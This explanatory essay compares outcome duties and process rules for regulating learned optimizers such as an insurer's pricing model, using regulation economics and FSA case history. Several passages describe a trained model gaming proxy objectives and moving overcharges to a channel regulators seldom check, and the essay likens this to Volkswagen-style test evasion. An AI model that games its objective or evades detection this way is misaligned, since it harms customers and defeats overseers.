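# Outcome-based duties and process rules for governing learned optimizers

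## What are outcome duties and process rules, and what is a learned optimizer?

Regulators use two broad kinds of rules for firms. An outcome-based duty requires a firm to achieve a stated result, or to make reasonable efforts to achieve it, and lets the firm choose the method. A process rule governs how the firm does the work, including the inputs it may use, the steps it follows, the tests it runs and the records it keeps. Lawyers and economists have compared the two for decades, mostly as they apply to factories, builders and banks. They did not have to consider systems that learn their own methods through training, which many firms now use to make decisions.

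A car insurer might train a model to raise profit and use it to set the price it quotes each customer for renewing a one-year policy. A regulator that wants these prices to be fair could order the insurer to charge fair prices and let it decide how. It could instead forbid the insurer to feed the model certain facts about customers, or require a named person to approve every change to the model.

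*Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry* (2019) describes two models much like this one and reports results on real data from the insurance division of the Spanish bank BBVA. One maximizes revenue from renewals. The other maximizes revenue while keeping the share of customers who stay at or above a set threshold. Neither model includes fairness to the customer as a criterion.

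### Ends and means, specific and general

A regulator must decide whether the law sets an end or a means, and whether its wording is specific or general. People often describe this as a choice between rules and principles, which combines the two questions.

Whether a directive sets an end or a means is best kept separate from how precise it is, but the two questions are easily confused. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a research paper for the UK government, imagines a regulator who wants fewer motorway accidents and can either set a limit of 70 miles per hour or tell drivers to drive safely at all times. With the speed limit, the regulator decides in advance what the law requires, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to check compliance. With the general instruction, the driver decides what counts as safe, and the officer has to judge whether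 she got it right. Decker calls the first approach rules-based and the second goals-based, and he treats performance-based and outcomes-based regulation as other names for the second. He describes goals-based directives as generally imprecise, though he allows that goals vary in how specific they are. An emissions limit sets an end, since the factory may meet it however it likes, yet it is as exact as any speed limit.

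| | Ends: what must result | Means: how the firm does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Performance standard: a factory keeps its emissions under a set limit, checked by a set test | Prescriptive rule: an insurer may not use a named input, such as the number of years a customer has stayed |
| General | Fair-value duty: the price is reasonable relative to the benefits the customer receives | Management-based regulation: a firm identifies its own risks, plans for them and documents the plan |

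The table lists outcome-based duties in the left-hand column and process rules in the right. Principles-based regulation, which states the regulator's expectations in broad terms, covers the whole bottom row because a principle can describe a result (customers get fair value) or a way of behaving (the firm acts with integrity). The fair-value duty comes from the UK's Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies to firms that serve retail customers.

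The table adapts a scheme by the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese. Coglianese (2024), in *Rule Design*, also separates ends from means, but his other axis runs from "micro" to "macro" rather than from specific to general. A micro rule targets one contributor to a problem, and a macro rule targets the problem itself. The same scheme organizes *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a US National Academies study of safety rules for hazardous industries. Micro rules tend to be specific and macro rules general, so the two versions of the table mostly agree. They differ on American fuel-economy rules, which are macro because they target the ultimate goal directly, but specific because they set each carmaker a number for its fleet average. The specific-to-general axis is more useful for the insurer because an engineer can put a number into a training objective, but not the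 word "fair".

Management-based regulation is the type people most often misclassify. It leaves firms so much discretion that some safety professionals call it performance-based, a label others give to emissions limits. The National Academies committee points out that such rules still prescribe actions, since a firm must analyse its risks and write a plan and may not do something else instead. An insurer could fully comply with a duty to manage its pricing risks and still overcharge people. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, list several earlier terms for much the same idea, including "process-based" standards and "enforced self-regulation". Decker cites an argument that the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, used "principles-based" for several distinct approaches, some of them closer to management-based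 regulation.

Many legal commands also combine means and ends. For example, a rule may require workers to wear protective equipment, which is a means, and require the equipment to pass a fire test, which is an end.

### Programs that people write and systems that people train

An older pricing program is a list of instructions. An actuary might start from a driver's expected claims, add a fifth for costs, and add £30 after an accident. If the regulator objects to the £30, the actuary can find the line that adds it and explain why it is there.

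Machine learning works differently. As Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, developers do not program each parameter of a model by hand. They specify an objective, meaning the quantity they want the system to increase, and a learning algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the system scores well on it. A learned optimizer is a system that comes out of such training and finds its own strategies for scoring well. (Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for learned training algorithms and for trained models that search internally, which Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimizers.)

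Some invented numbers show what "finds its own strategies" means for the insurer. Suppose a policy costs £300 to provide, and the model can quote £350 or £450. If the customer renews, the model's reward is the price minus the cost; if the customer leaves, the reward is zero. So the expected reward from a price p is

r(p) × (p − 300),

where r(p) is the chance that the customer renews at that price. Now suppose that customers who compare quotes renew 90 per cent of the time at £350 and 20 per cent of the time at £450. For them the lower price earns £45 on average and the higher one £30, so training settles on £350. Customers who never compare quotes renew 95 per cent of the time at £350 and 90 per cent of the time at £450. For them the figures are £47.50 and £135, and training settles on £450.

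Nobody at the insurer wrote an instruction to charge inattentive people £100 more. The strategy follows from the reward and whatever data separates the two groups. No line of code contains it, so an actuary could not point to one to explain the £100, as they could when the regulator asks about the £30.

An actual system has to set prices over several years, because this year's price affects who is still a customer next year. The BBVA models represent renewal pricing as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a chain of decisions. At each step the system observes a state (what the insurer knows about its customers), takes an action (a price change) and receives a reward. Reinforcement learning, the training method in that work, searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over the whole chain.

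Pricing agents are the simplest learned optimizers to think about because their objective is money. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or search results a person sees, usually have an objective built from clicks, viewing time or ratings. The research organization Ought gives the example of a search engine that developers tune until users rate its results highly.

Language-model agents are more complicated. They are language models with tools that let them send messages, run code or move money. Developers first train the model to do well on many tasks, and then a user or firm states a particular goal in words. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), for example, a person asks an AI financial adviser to maximize the chance of a comfortable minimum of wealth at retirement. For such agents to work in finance, someone has to record what the agent is trying to achieve,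 for whom and why. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists this "goal data" among the foundations that do not yet fully exist.

The distinction between results and methods also applies to training. Ought separates outcome-based machine learning, where developers reward a system for its final results, from process-based machine learning, where they break the task into steps that people understand and supervise each one. An outcome-based business adviser trains on the returns its decisions produced, while a process-based one learns to imitate decisions that a well-informed human supervisor approved beforehand. Ought prefers the process-based approach because it expects more capable systems to eventually game any measure of outcomes, but its post offers no experiment to support this prediction. A regulator's choice between outcome duties and process rules is separate from a developer's choice of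 training method, so an insurer with a legal duty to provide fair value may still train its model on profit.

### From the duty to the objective

The duty binds the insurer rather than the model, which has only an objective. Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance, whether they built an AI system or bought it. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) judged the regulator's outcomes-based framework sound and found that firms and other respondents did not want it changed. He also warned that accountability becomes harder to trace as systems become more autonomous, and he listed opaque or individualized pricing among the risks to consumers.

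So someone at the insurer has to turn "reasonable relative to the benefits" into a quantity that a training run can compute. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this job to drafting a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party owes in every circumstance, and they have long accepted that almost nobody can write one. The drafters cannot foresee everything, foresight costs money, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop, and it does not say so. Reward functions fall short for similar reasons: designers overlook cases, they save effort, and they do not know how to make a machine learn some of the things they care about. Hadfield-Menell and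 Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and shared custom supply the missing terms. A fair-value duty relies on similar help. Its drafters kept it general on purpose, expecting firms, and later the regulator or a judge, to work out what it requires in cases nobody listed. A reward function assigns a number to every price the model might quote, even in situations its designer never considered, and training adjusts the model according to those numbers, which leaves no gaps for anyone to fill. Decker observes that the content of a goals-based law is worked out when the firm applies it. With a trained model, the insurer's staff exercise most of that judgement months earlier, when they choose the objective.

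They might, for instance, reason that customers who feel cheated leave, and so add a minimum retention rate like the one in the BBVA study. If the minimum in the invented example were 90 per cent, the prices found in training would already meet it, because exactly 90 per cent of each group renews at those prices. The inattentive customers would still pay £450 without anyone having disobeyed an instruction.

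The insurer can revise the reward after seeing the results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count planned revision among the ordinary reasons for starting with an imperfect reward, and it is probably the best answer to the problem, provided somebody notices what went wrong. Language-model agents may also narrow the gap, since they can be given a legal standard in words. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* treats a prompt as an informal contract and uses legal standards to convey its spirit. The prompt is still an incomplete contract, because training never covers every situation the agent will meet, and how an agent applies the word "fair" depends on that training.

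### Goodhart's law

Retention in this example is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing somebody wants. While people at the insurer set prices by hand, high retention may well have gone with fair treatment. Training breaks that link by finding the customers who stay whatever they pay. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The familiar wording, which *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo) credits to Strathern in 1997, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own version, as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives it, is that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. When a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose, researchers call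 it specification gaming.

Despite its name the law does not hold everywhere, and recent mathematical work tries to say when it does. Write the measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ.

If we keep only the strategies with the highest M and raise the cut-off, the effect on their average G depends on the tails of the distributions of G and the error, meaning how readily each produces extreme values, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). If G has the heavier tail, the top scorers are mostly strategies that really are good, and increasing M continues to help. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to G's, the top scorers are increasingly those with the largest errors. The link between M and G then fades to nothing, and further optimization is useless. In the worst case the link turns negative, and every further gain in M makes the true result worse.

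Earlier treatments assumed that the error was independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dropping it does not change the kind of Goodhart effect when the goal and the error both have light tails. They also construct a case of over-optimization in which the goal has a light tail and the error has a heavy one.

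The insurer's situation looks close to that last case. There is a limit to how much a car policy can benefit its buyer, but no similar natural limit on the profit from a customer who never checks the price. This is a guess about the shapes of two distributions, and an insurer would need its own data to confirm it. If it is right, a more thorough search makes matters worse, because trying more strategies reaches further into the tail.

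According to Decker, outcome duties are based on the assumption that firms will think harder about how to achieve the regulator's objective if they can choose their own methods. The insurer's staff may do that, but their model tries more combinations of price and customer than any of them could review, and it keeps the ones that raise profit. It is unclear whether freedom of method still helps when a model chooses the method and searches more extensively than its overseer can.

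## When does theory favour regulating results, and when methods?

Economic arguments for letting firms choose their methods rest mostly on information. An insurer knows its customers and costs better than a regulator does, so it is better placed to decide how to reach a required result. The arguments for prescribing methods rest mostly on incentives, since a firm that will not pay for the harm it causes has little reason to use its knowledge to prevent that harm. Both sets of arguments predate machine learning and rely on assumptions about the regulated party that may not hold for a trained pricing model.

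### Deciding in advance or afterwards

A regulator can work out in advance what a ban on unfair prices forbids and publish the answer, or it can leave the question to firms and, once a dispute arises, to a court. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard, and compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to write, but a standard costs more to use because every firm has to predict what a court would decide, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to decide it. In an invented example where settling a question in advance costs £1 million and settling it afresh costs £20,000 each time, the rule is cheaper once the question has come up more than 50 times.

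Kaplow also expects rules to influence conduct more, because firms can easily find out what a rule requires before they act. He treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate choice from whether to use a rule or a standard. Because a regulator can write a complicated rule, the frequent complaint that rules forbid harmless conduct and permit harmful conduct applies to simple laws, not to rules in general. His distinction between rules and standards is also separate from the one between regulating results and regulating methods. An emissions limit, which regulates a result, and a ban on a pricing input, which regulates a method, are both rules, while a fair-value duty is a standard.

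Rules have an advantage in automated pricing while the same question keeps recurring, as it may millions of times a year at a large insurer, but retraining the model can change the question. Decker reports that goals-based regulation has appealed most in fast-moving sectors such as financial services. Prescriptive rules appeal more in simple, recurring situations, and some commentators want them as a backstop wherever a failure could be catastrophic, as in nuclear power. But when a US presidential inquiry examined the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, it found that regulation had produced "rule-following automatons". Decker found little empirical work comparing the two approaches systematically, so the case for either rests largely on theoretical models and individual examples.

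### Paying for harm or meeting a standard of care

The economics of accidents shows the choice between regulating results and methods most clearly. Under liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes but chooses its own precautions, which is close to a pure outcome rule. Under safety regulation, the firm must take the precautions the regulator requires, whether or not harm follows. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four considerations. Liability is favoured because firms usually know their own risks better than regulators do, and because it is usually cheaper to administer. Regulation does better when firms could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or might never be sued for it. Shavell thought the law broadly followed this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious health and environmental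 hazards.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, made the trade-off exact. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the firm minimizes the total cost of care and expected harm,

x + p(x) × h.

A firm that is liable for harm minimizes something slightly different,

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y},

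where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is the value of the firm's assets. The expression min{h, y} means whichever is smaller, since a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a lawsuit is certain and the assets cover the harm, the two formulas match and the firm takes the right amount of care without any instruction. Otherwise it takes too little. A firm that could do £10 million of harm, but has only £2 million and a 50 per cent chance of being sued, takes as much care as if the harm were £1 million.

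Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator in the model knows only how harm varies across firms, not which firm is which, so it has to set one standard for everybody. The best single standard suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation therefore beats liability if q or y is low enough, or if firms are so alike that one standard fits nearly all of them. Where liability is weak but still has some effect, it works best to use both. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would with regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

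Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. *The judgment proof problem* (1986), also by Shavell, explains why such a party may not want liability insurance, which would cover the shortfall. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium goes to insuring $70,000 that he could never have paid. He may sensibly buy less cover, or none. If he does buy it, he may take less care unless the insurer can monitor him. A small software company that supplies a pricing model to many large insurers could easily be in this position.

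### Fines, damages and a hidden channel

An invented example shows how such penalties act on a system that optimizes. Suppose an insurer's pricing system overcharges 20 customers by £x each. The customers lose £20x, but the insurer gains only £(20x − x²), because some of them take their other business elsewhere. With no penalty, the system settles on x = 10, where the insurer gains £100 and the customers lose £200.

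Now suppose the regulator imposes a fixed fine of £150 and has a 0.25 chance of detecting an overcharge. The expected fine is £37.50 whatever the size of the overcharge, so it does not change which overcharge is most profitable. The system still sets an overcharge of £10, and the insurer expects to make £62.50. A fixed fine would have to exceed £400 to have any effect on the overcharge, and it would then stop it completely.

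Damages of four times the harm work better. The expected payment is 0.25 × 4 × 20x, or 20x, which cancels the insurer's revenue from the overcharge and leaves it with −x². The best overcharge is zero. In general, if q is the chance of detection and m is the multiple of harm that the insurer pays, the most profitable overcharge is

10 × (1 − qm),

or zero if qm is 1 or more. So the regulator needs a multiple of at least 1/q.

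Penalties that scale with harm steer an optimizer only where someone detects the harm. Suppose the system moves the overcharge from the renewal price, which the regulator samples regularly, to the interest on monthly instalments, which the regulator seldom checks. If the chance of detection there is 0.05, the expected damages fall to 4x and the overcharge returns to £8.

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Most profitable overcharge | Insurer's expected gain | Customers' loss |
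|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | £10 | £100 | £200 |
| Fixed fine of £150 | 0.25 | £10 | £62.50 | £200 |
| Four times the harm | 0.25 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Four times the harm | 0.05 | £8 | £64 | £160 |
| Twenty times the harm, but the insurer has only £1,000 | 0.05 | £10 | £50 | £200 |

The last row shows what can happen if the regulator learns of the channel and raises the multiple to 20, which should be enough according to the formula. An overcharge of just £2.50 now carries damages of £1,000, which is all the insurer has. A larger overcharge costs the insurer nothing extra, so the damages act like a fixed fine. The overcharge goes back up to £10, and the higher penalty leaves customers worse off.

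A tax does not depend on anyone bringing a lawsuit. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for injurers escaping suit. But to set the tax, the state has to estimate the expected harm, which it can hardly do for a strategy it has not noticed.

The example also assumes that the system's objective includes the expected penalty. If the insurer's staff train the model on revenue before penalties, it will overcharge by £10 in every row of the table. Researchers have begun to test damages on simulated sellers run by language models, where it is easier than in a real company to control whether the objective includes the penalty.

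### When results are hard to measure

Low detection is one form of a wider problem, which is that regulators often cannot measure the result they care about. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and say a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. Their advice depends on whether the regulator can measure the output and whether the firms are alike. If it can measure the output and the firms differ, a performance standard lets each firm find its cheapest method. If it cannot measure the output but the firms are much alike, it can prescribe a technology that works for all of them. If the output is hard to measure and the firms also differ, neither approach works well, and Coglianese and Lazer recommend regulating how firms plan.

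Food safety is one of their cases. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which rarely detects microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at each stage of production and identify the points where they could control them. Each firm sets its own limits at those points, monitors them and keeps records. Its plan does not need advance approval, but inspectors can review it and find it inadequate, and the firm is still in violation if it ships contaminated food.

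Fair value in insurance seems to belong in the same category as microbes in food, because it is hard to measure and insurers differ in their customers and products. Coglianese and Lazer's analysis would then favour requiring insurers to plan how to prevent unfair pricing, though they warn that it is often unclear what good management consists of. A failed plan may also be harder to detect in insurance. Contaminated meat makes people ill, so the regulator eventually learns that a plan has failed, whereas a customer who overpays for car insurance may never find out.

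A regulator might instead measure the parts of fair treatment it can, such as complaints or how quickly firms pay claims, and reward them on those measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can be worse than measuring nothing. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills tested.

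In a simple version of their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, and chooses them to maximize

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where α₁ and α₂ are the rates of bonus pay and C is the personal cost of effort, which depends only on the total. If the employer cannot measure the second task, α₂ is zero. Any bonus at all for the first task then draws every bit of effort away from the second, since an hour costs the employee the same either way and only one kind of hour pays. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. The model supposes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without one.

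This last assumption fails for a learned optimizer. If the reward is the same whatever the system does, reinforcement learning has nothing to improve, so a developer cannot give a pricing model the equivalent of a fixed wage and hope that it does a decent job. The closest alternative is to train the model to imitate decisions that people have approved, but then the firm gives up much of what it wanted from optimization.

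Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies apply better to learned optimizers. They find that employers should restrict outside activities most when performance in the main job is hard to measure. Salespeople on commission can be allowed some personal business during office hours, because the commission rewards them for focusing on sales, but bureaucrats on a fixed wage should be allowed less. By the same reasoning, a regulator that cannot measure fair value has more reason to restrict what a pricing system may do. They also recommend assigning easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. An insurer could let a model optimize fraud detection, if it can check the model's answers later, and leave renewal discounts to staff.

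### Judging the decision policy before use

Training produces a finished decision policy, which a regulator of human decisions never gets to see. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) argues that regulators should therefore judge the policy itself, after training but before release. A bank can give the regulator a trained model, but it cannot write down in advance exactly how a loan officer will use her discretion.

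Gillis and colleagues call this "ex-interim" regulation and compare it with two alternatives. A ban on certain inputs is set before training, so it cannot take account of what the data turn out to contain. Penalties for bad results are imposed after release, when luck has also affected those results. A lender with a sensible policy may see many defaults in a recession, and a reckless lender may escape penalties in a boom.

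The paper illustrates the difference with a lender that can adopt either a risky policy, which lends to many people, or a conservative one. Good and bad economic times are equally likely overall, but the training data contain a signal about which is coming. The signal is favourable three times out of four, and good times then follow with probability 2/3. After an unfavourable signal, bad times are certain. The regulator wants risky lending after a favourable signal and conservative lending after an unfavourable one, but the lender makes more money from risky lending in both cases.

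| Regime | Regulator's expected payoff | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty when a bad result occurs | 2 | 2.5 |
| Review of the policy before release, at cost c | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Review only after a bad result | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

Without a rule, the lender always chooses the risky policy, which is worth 5 to the regulator in good times and −1 in bad times, an average of 2. A heavy penalty for bad results makes the lender choose conservative lending even when the clue is hopeful, and the regulator again gets 2. A ban on using the clue would change nothing, because the lender prefers risky lending without it. Reviewing the policy lets the regulator require the right choice after each clue, which is worth 3 when the clue is hopeful and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.75. The review is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 0.75.

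The comparison depends on how heavy the penalty is. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a lighter penalty, which only cancelled the lender's profit after a bad result, would also produce the right lending in this example without any review. A review has an advantage when the regulator cannot set the penalty so precisely. If good times sometimes followed even a bad clue, the lender might gamble on them, and limits on its liability might keep the penalty too small to stop it. With unlimited penalties and an exact measure of harm, the regulator could align the lender's incentives through results alone.

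In the last row, the regulator reviews the policy only if it was the risky one and bad times followed. This happens a quarter of the time, when a hopeful clue proves wrong, so the expected cost falls to c/4. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) identifies a similar saving in ordinary negligence law, where courts examine a defendant's care only after an accident. But some borrowers have already been harmed by the time of the review, and the regulator must notice the harm to begin one, so an overcharge hidden in instalment interest would not lead to a review.

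A regulator also has to understand the policy well enough to judge it. For a large neural network, it will probably rely on a simplified description, and Gillis and colleagues stress that this description must capture whatever the firm and the regulator disagree about. A description that did not distinguish risky from conservative lending would be useless here, however accurate it was otherwise. They discuss explainers, which show how the policy responds to a few chosen variables, and stress tests, which run it on chosen cases. In the earlier example of renewal pricing, a tester could ask for quotes for two customers who differ only in whether they compare prices. A gap of £100 would reveal the problem without anyone reading the model's parameters.

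Gillis and colleagues still think rules that apply before training can be useful. Banning an input makes sense if reviews are very expensive, or if the regulator objects to the input itself. Limiting firms to simple models can be worthwhile if firms lose little by using them, or if the firm's aims conflict severely with the regulator's.

### Which assumptions change for a learned system

In Shavell's 1983 model, every firm faces the same chance q of a lawsuit, however it causes the harm. A system that searches over strategies can change q by changing strategy, and if penalties count in its reward, training favours strategies that rarely incur them. The regulator would then need to know the lowest q among all the strategies that training might reach, and the average observed in past cases could be far higher. Human firms also look for gaps in enforcement, so the difference is one of degree,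 but it could be large because trying another strategy takes a model so little compute.

Search also weakens the argument that firms know their own risks best. Liability does well in Shavell's model because each firm understands the risk it creates, but an insurer may not know that its pricing model has learned to overcharge inattentive customers. In an extension, Shavell shows that firms that underestimate a risk take even less care than weak penalties alone would lead them to take. Liability still gives the insurer a reason to investigate, whereas a ban on one input does not, because the insurer can comply without learning anything about its prices.

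A model's speed matters because it can do a lot of harm before anyone imposes a penalty. If it overcharges a million customers by £100 each in one renewal cycle, the harm reaches £100 million before a regulator has looked at a full year of data. A firm that could easily pay for one manager's mistakes might be unable to pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem extends to larger companies. This risk favours checking models before release. However, if the insurer monitors prices closely, it can limit the damage by correcting the model quickly.

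Opacity makes reviews more expensive and methods harder to regulate, since a regulator cannot tell which input to ban if it does not know how a model identifies inattentive customers. Opacity interferes less with measuring results, because anyone with the price records and a good measure of fair value can find an overcharge without understanding the model.

Easier testing is the change that most favours reviewing the policy. A model can quickly quote for 100,000 imaginary customers without harming anyone, which a human pricing manager could not do. The results are of little use unless the insurer releases the policy that the regulator tested. Gillis and colleagues note that repeated small trials already blur the line between development and deployment, and a model that continues to learn after release may soon have a different policy. The model must also behave in use as it did in the test,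 unlike the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. A test also covers only what the tester thought to include. If the regulator tests only renewal prices, it will miss the overcharge that the model moved to instalment interest.

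## How have outcome duties worked in financial regulation?

The fair-value duty is the latest of several broad duties that British regulators have placed on financial firms. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA replaced in 2013, supervised firms under 11 Principles for Businesses and a detailed rulebook. Some of the Principles concern conduct, such as acting with integrity, and others come closer to requiring a result, such as treating customers fairly. Their history is evidence of what happens when a regulator tries to enforce such duties, though nearly all of it concerns people's decisions rather than those of trained models.

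### The FSA's turn to principles

In April 2007 the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) announced that it would rely more on principles and less on detailed rules (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation*, 2007). *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) lists the FSA's four reasons. The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products, and that a long rulebook led firms to follow its letter and lose sight of its purpose. It also expected rules about outcomes to stay useful for longer as markets changed, and senior managers and small firms to find principles easier to absorb than detailed rules. The change also had political support because London was competing with New York for financial business. Companies were enthusiastic, but Compliance Week also found sceptics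 who thought the benefits might prove illusory.

The FSA's new rulebook on how firms deal with customers was to be about half the length of the old one, according to Investment Executive. The whole Handbook still ran to several thousand pages, partly because EU law limited what the FSA could remove. With fewer rules, the FSA's staff had to use more judgement. The FSA planned to spend an extra £50 million over three years on improving the organization, including its staff, according to the National Audit Office (NAO, 2007), which audits British public bodies.

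Regulation could still be intrusive with a shorter rulebook. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes the Treating Customers Fairly programme, in which the FSA expanded a single Principle into six goals. These included that products should perform as firms had led customers to expect, and that customers should face no unreasonable barriers to switching provider, claiming or complaining. Firms devised their own systems for meeting the goals, but the FSA examined every stage from product design to after the sale, and firms had to show that they had put the customer's interests first at each one. When Black wrote, it was too early to tell whether the programme had reduced mis-selling.

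The best example of what principles can do is the FSA's case against Citigroup. In August 2004, the bank's traders used a program that placed sell orders on several European bond markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The orders disrupted some markets for days and closed at least one. No rule forbade the strategy, because neither the rule makers nor anyone else in the market had imagined it. The FSA relied only on two Principles, which required the bank to act with due care and to have adequate systems for managing risk. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up its profit of £9.96 million.

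Black concludes that the Principles made up for the regulator's limited foresight. A regulator needs the same help when a model finds a strategy nobody predicted. But the Citigroup trade was impossible to miss, and the penalty was too small to deter a trade that might escape notice. Leaving aside damage to its reputation, a bank that gains £9.96 million and pays £13.96 million if caught still profits on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 71 per cent.

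### Northern Rock and the financial crisis

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied largely on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, it ran short of cash, and in September its depositors queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The government nationalized it in February 2008.

The FSA's monitoring of the bank was close and continuous on paper, but Black writes that it was actually remote and ad hoc, and that the rest of the organization assumed supervisors were doing far more than they were. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinizes financial regulators, called this a "substantial failure of regulation".

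Principles-based regulation took much of the blame for the wider crisis, and the FSA began to describe itself as "outcomes-focused" instead. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". Yet the 11 Principles stayed in force and the character of the rulebook did not change. The FSA mainly changed how it supervised the largest institutions. It increased its supervisory staff by 30 per cent and began interviewing firms' candidates for influential posts. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 candidates.

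Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chair in 2008, told the Treasury Committee that supervisors had thought their basic job was to check that "processes and procedures and systems were in place" and to leave business decisions to management. This was, in effect, management-based regulation. Nobody at the FSA was holding Northern Rock to a result, such as surviving for some months without new loans from the markets. The crisis therefore counts more against trusting firms' own plans than against requiring results. Black adds that detailed rules did not do particularly well in the crisis either.

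### The paradoxes of principles

Black's 2008 article describes seven paradoxes, or ways in which principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters promise. Two of them concern meaning. First, officials often settle on a precise reading of a generally worded principle. The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, do not specify how much of a company's share capital the public must be able to buy, but the exchange looks for at least 10 per cent, which helps only those who know the number. Second, principles use plain language so that firms will understand them, but the regulator's attempts to explain them can leave firms less sure what they mean. The FSA discussed Treating Customers Fairly in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each new one for hints of a change.

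Firms that are free to choose their own methods may stick to the safest ones if they cannot tell which the regulator will accept. Regulators can also hesitate to use broad powers, particularly if politicians do not support tough enforcement. Principles give compliance departments more work and may overload them. They can encourage an ethical culture, but they also make firms decide which compliance risks deserve attention, and this calculation can stifle that culture.

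Black considers her last paradox, about trust, the fundamental one. Principles can build trust between a regulator and a firm, but they work only if the two already trust each other to some extent. Trust in people gives a regulator less assurance when the firm uses a trained model. An insurer's managers might earn a regulator's trust over years, but their good intentions affect the model's prices only through the objective their staff give it and the checks their staff make on it.

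Black also argues that precise outcome targets are as easy to game as detailed rules, citing research on how British hospitals gamed government targets. She considers broad duties, such as acting fairly or in the client's best interests, hard to game. That seems right for a manager who has to justify a decision to a supervisor, but it is less clear for the insurer's model, which optimizes only a number that stands in for fairness.

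### The payment protection insurance case

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's repayments if they fell ill or lost their job. British banks sold millions of policies alongside loans and credit cards. Many buyers could never have made a successful claim, and some did not know they had bought a policy. The FSA had specific rules for selling insurance, but in August 2010 it told firms to judge complaints about PPI against the Principles as well. It also told them to look for patterns in the complaints, in case they owed money to customers who had not complained.

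The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to strike this policy down. It argued that a breach of a Principle could not create a duty to pay compensation, since customers have no right to sue over one. It also argued that a firm that followed the FSA's specific rules on a subject had done everything the law required on that subject. In April 2011 Mr Justice Ouseley rejected both arguments. He held that the Principles always apply, and that specific rules add to them without replacing them. Customers still could not sue for a breach, but the FSA could require firms to consider the Principles when they handled complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, could also consider them when it decided what was fair. The banks did not appeal, and the industry eventually paid out about £38 billion.

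A firm can therefore owe compensation for breaching a principle even if it has followed every specific rule. If the same reasoning applies to an insurer's pricing model, the insurer cannot defend unfair prices just by showing that the model used no forbidden input. Such a duty can also take effect slowly. In this case, banks had been selling PPI for well over a decade before the judgment, and many customers waited years more for their money.

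### What the Consumer Duty requires

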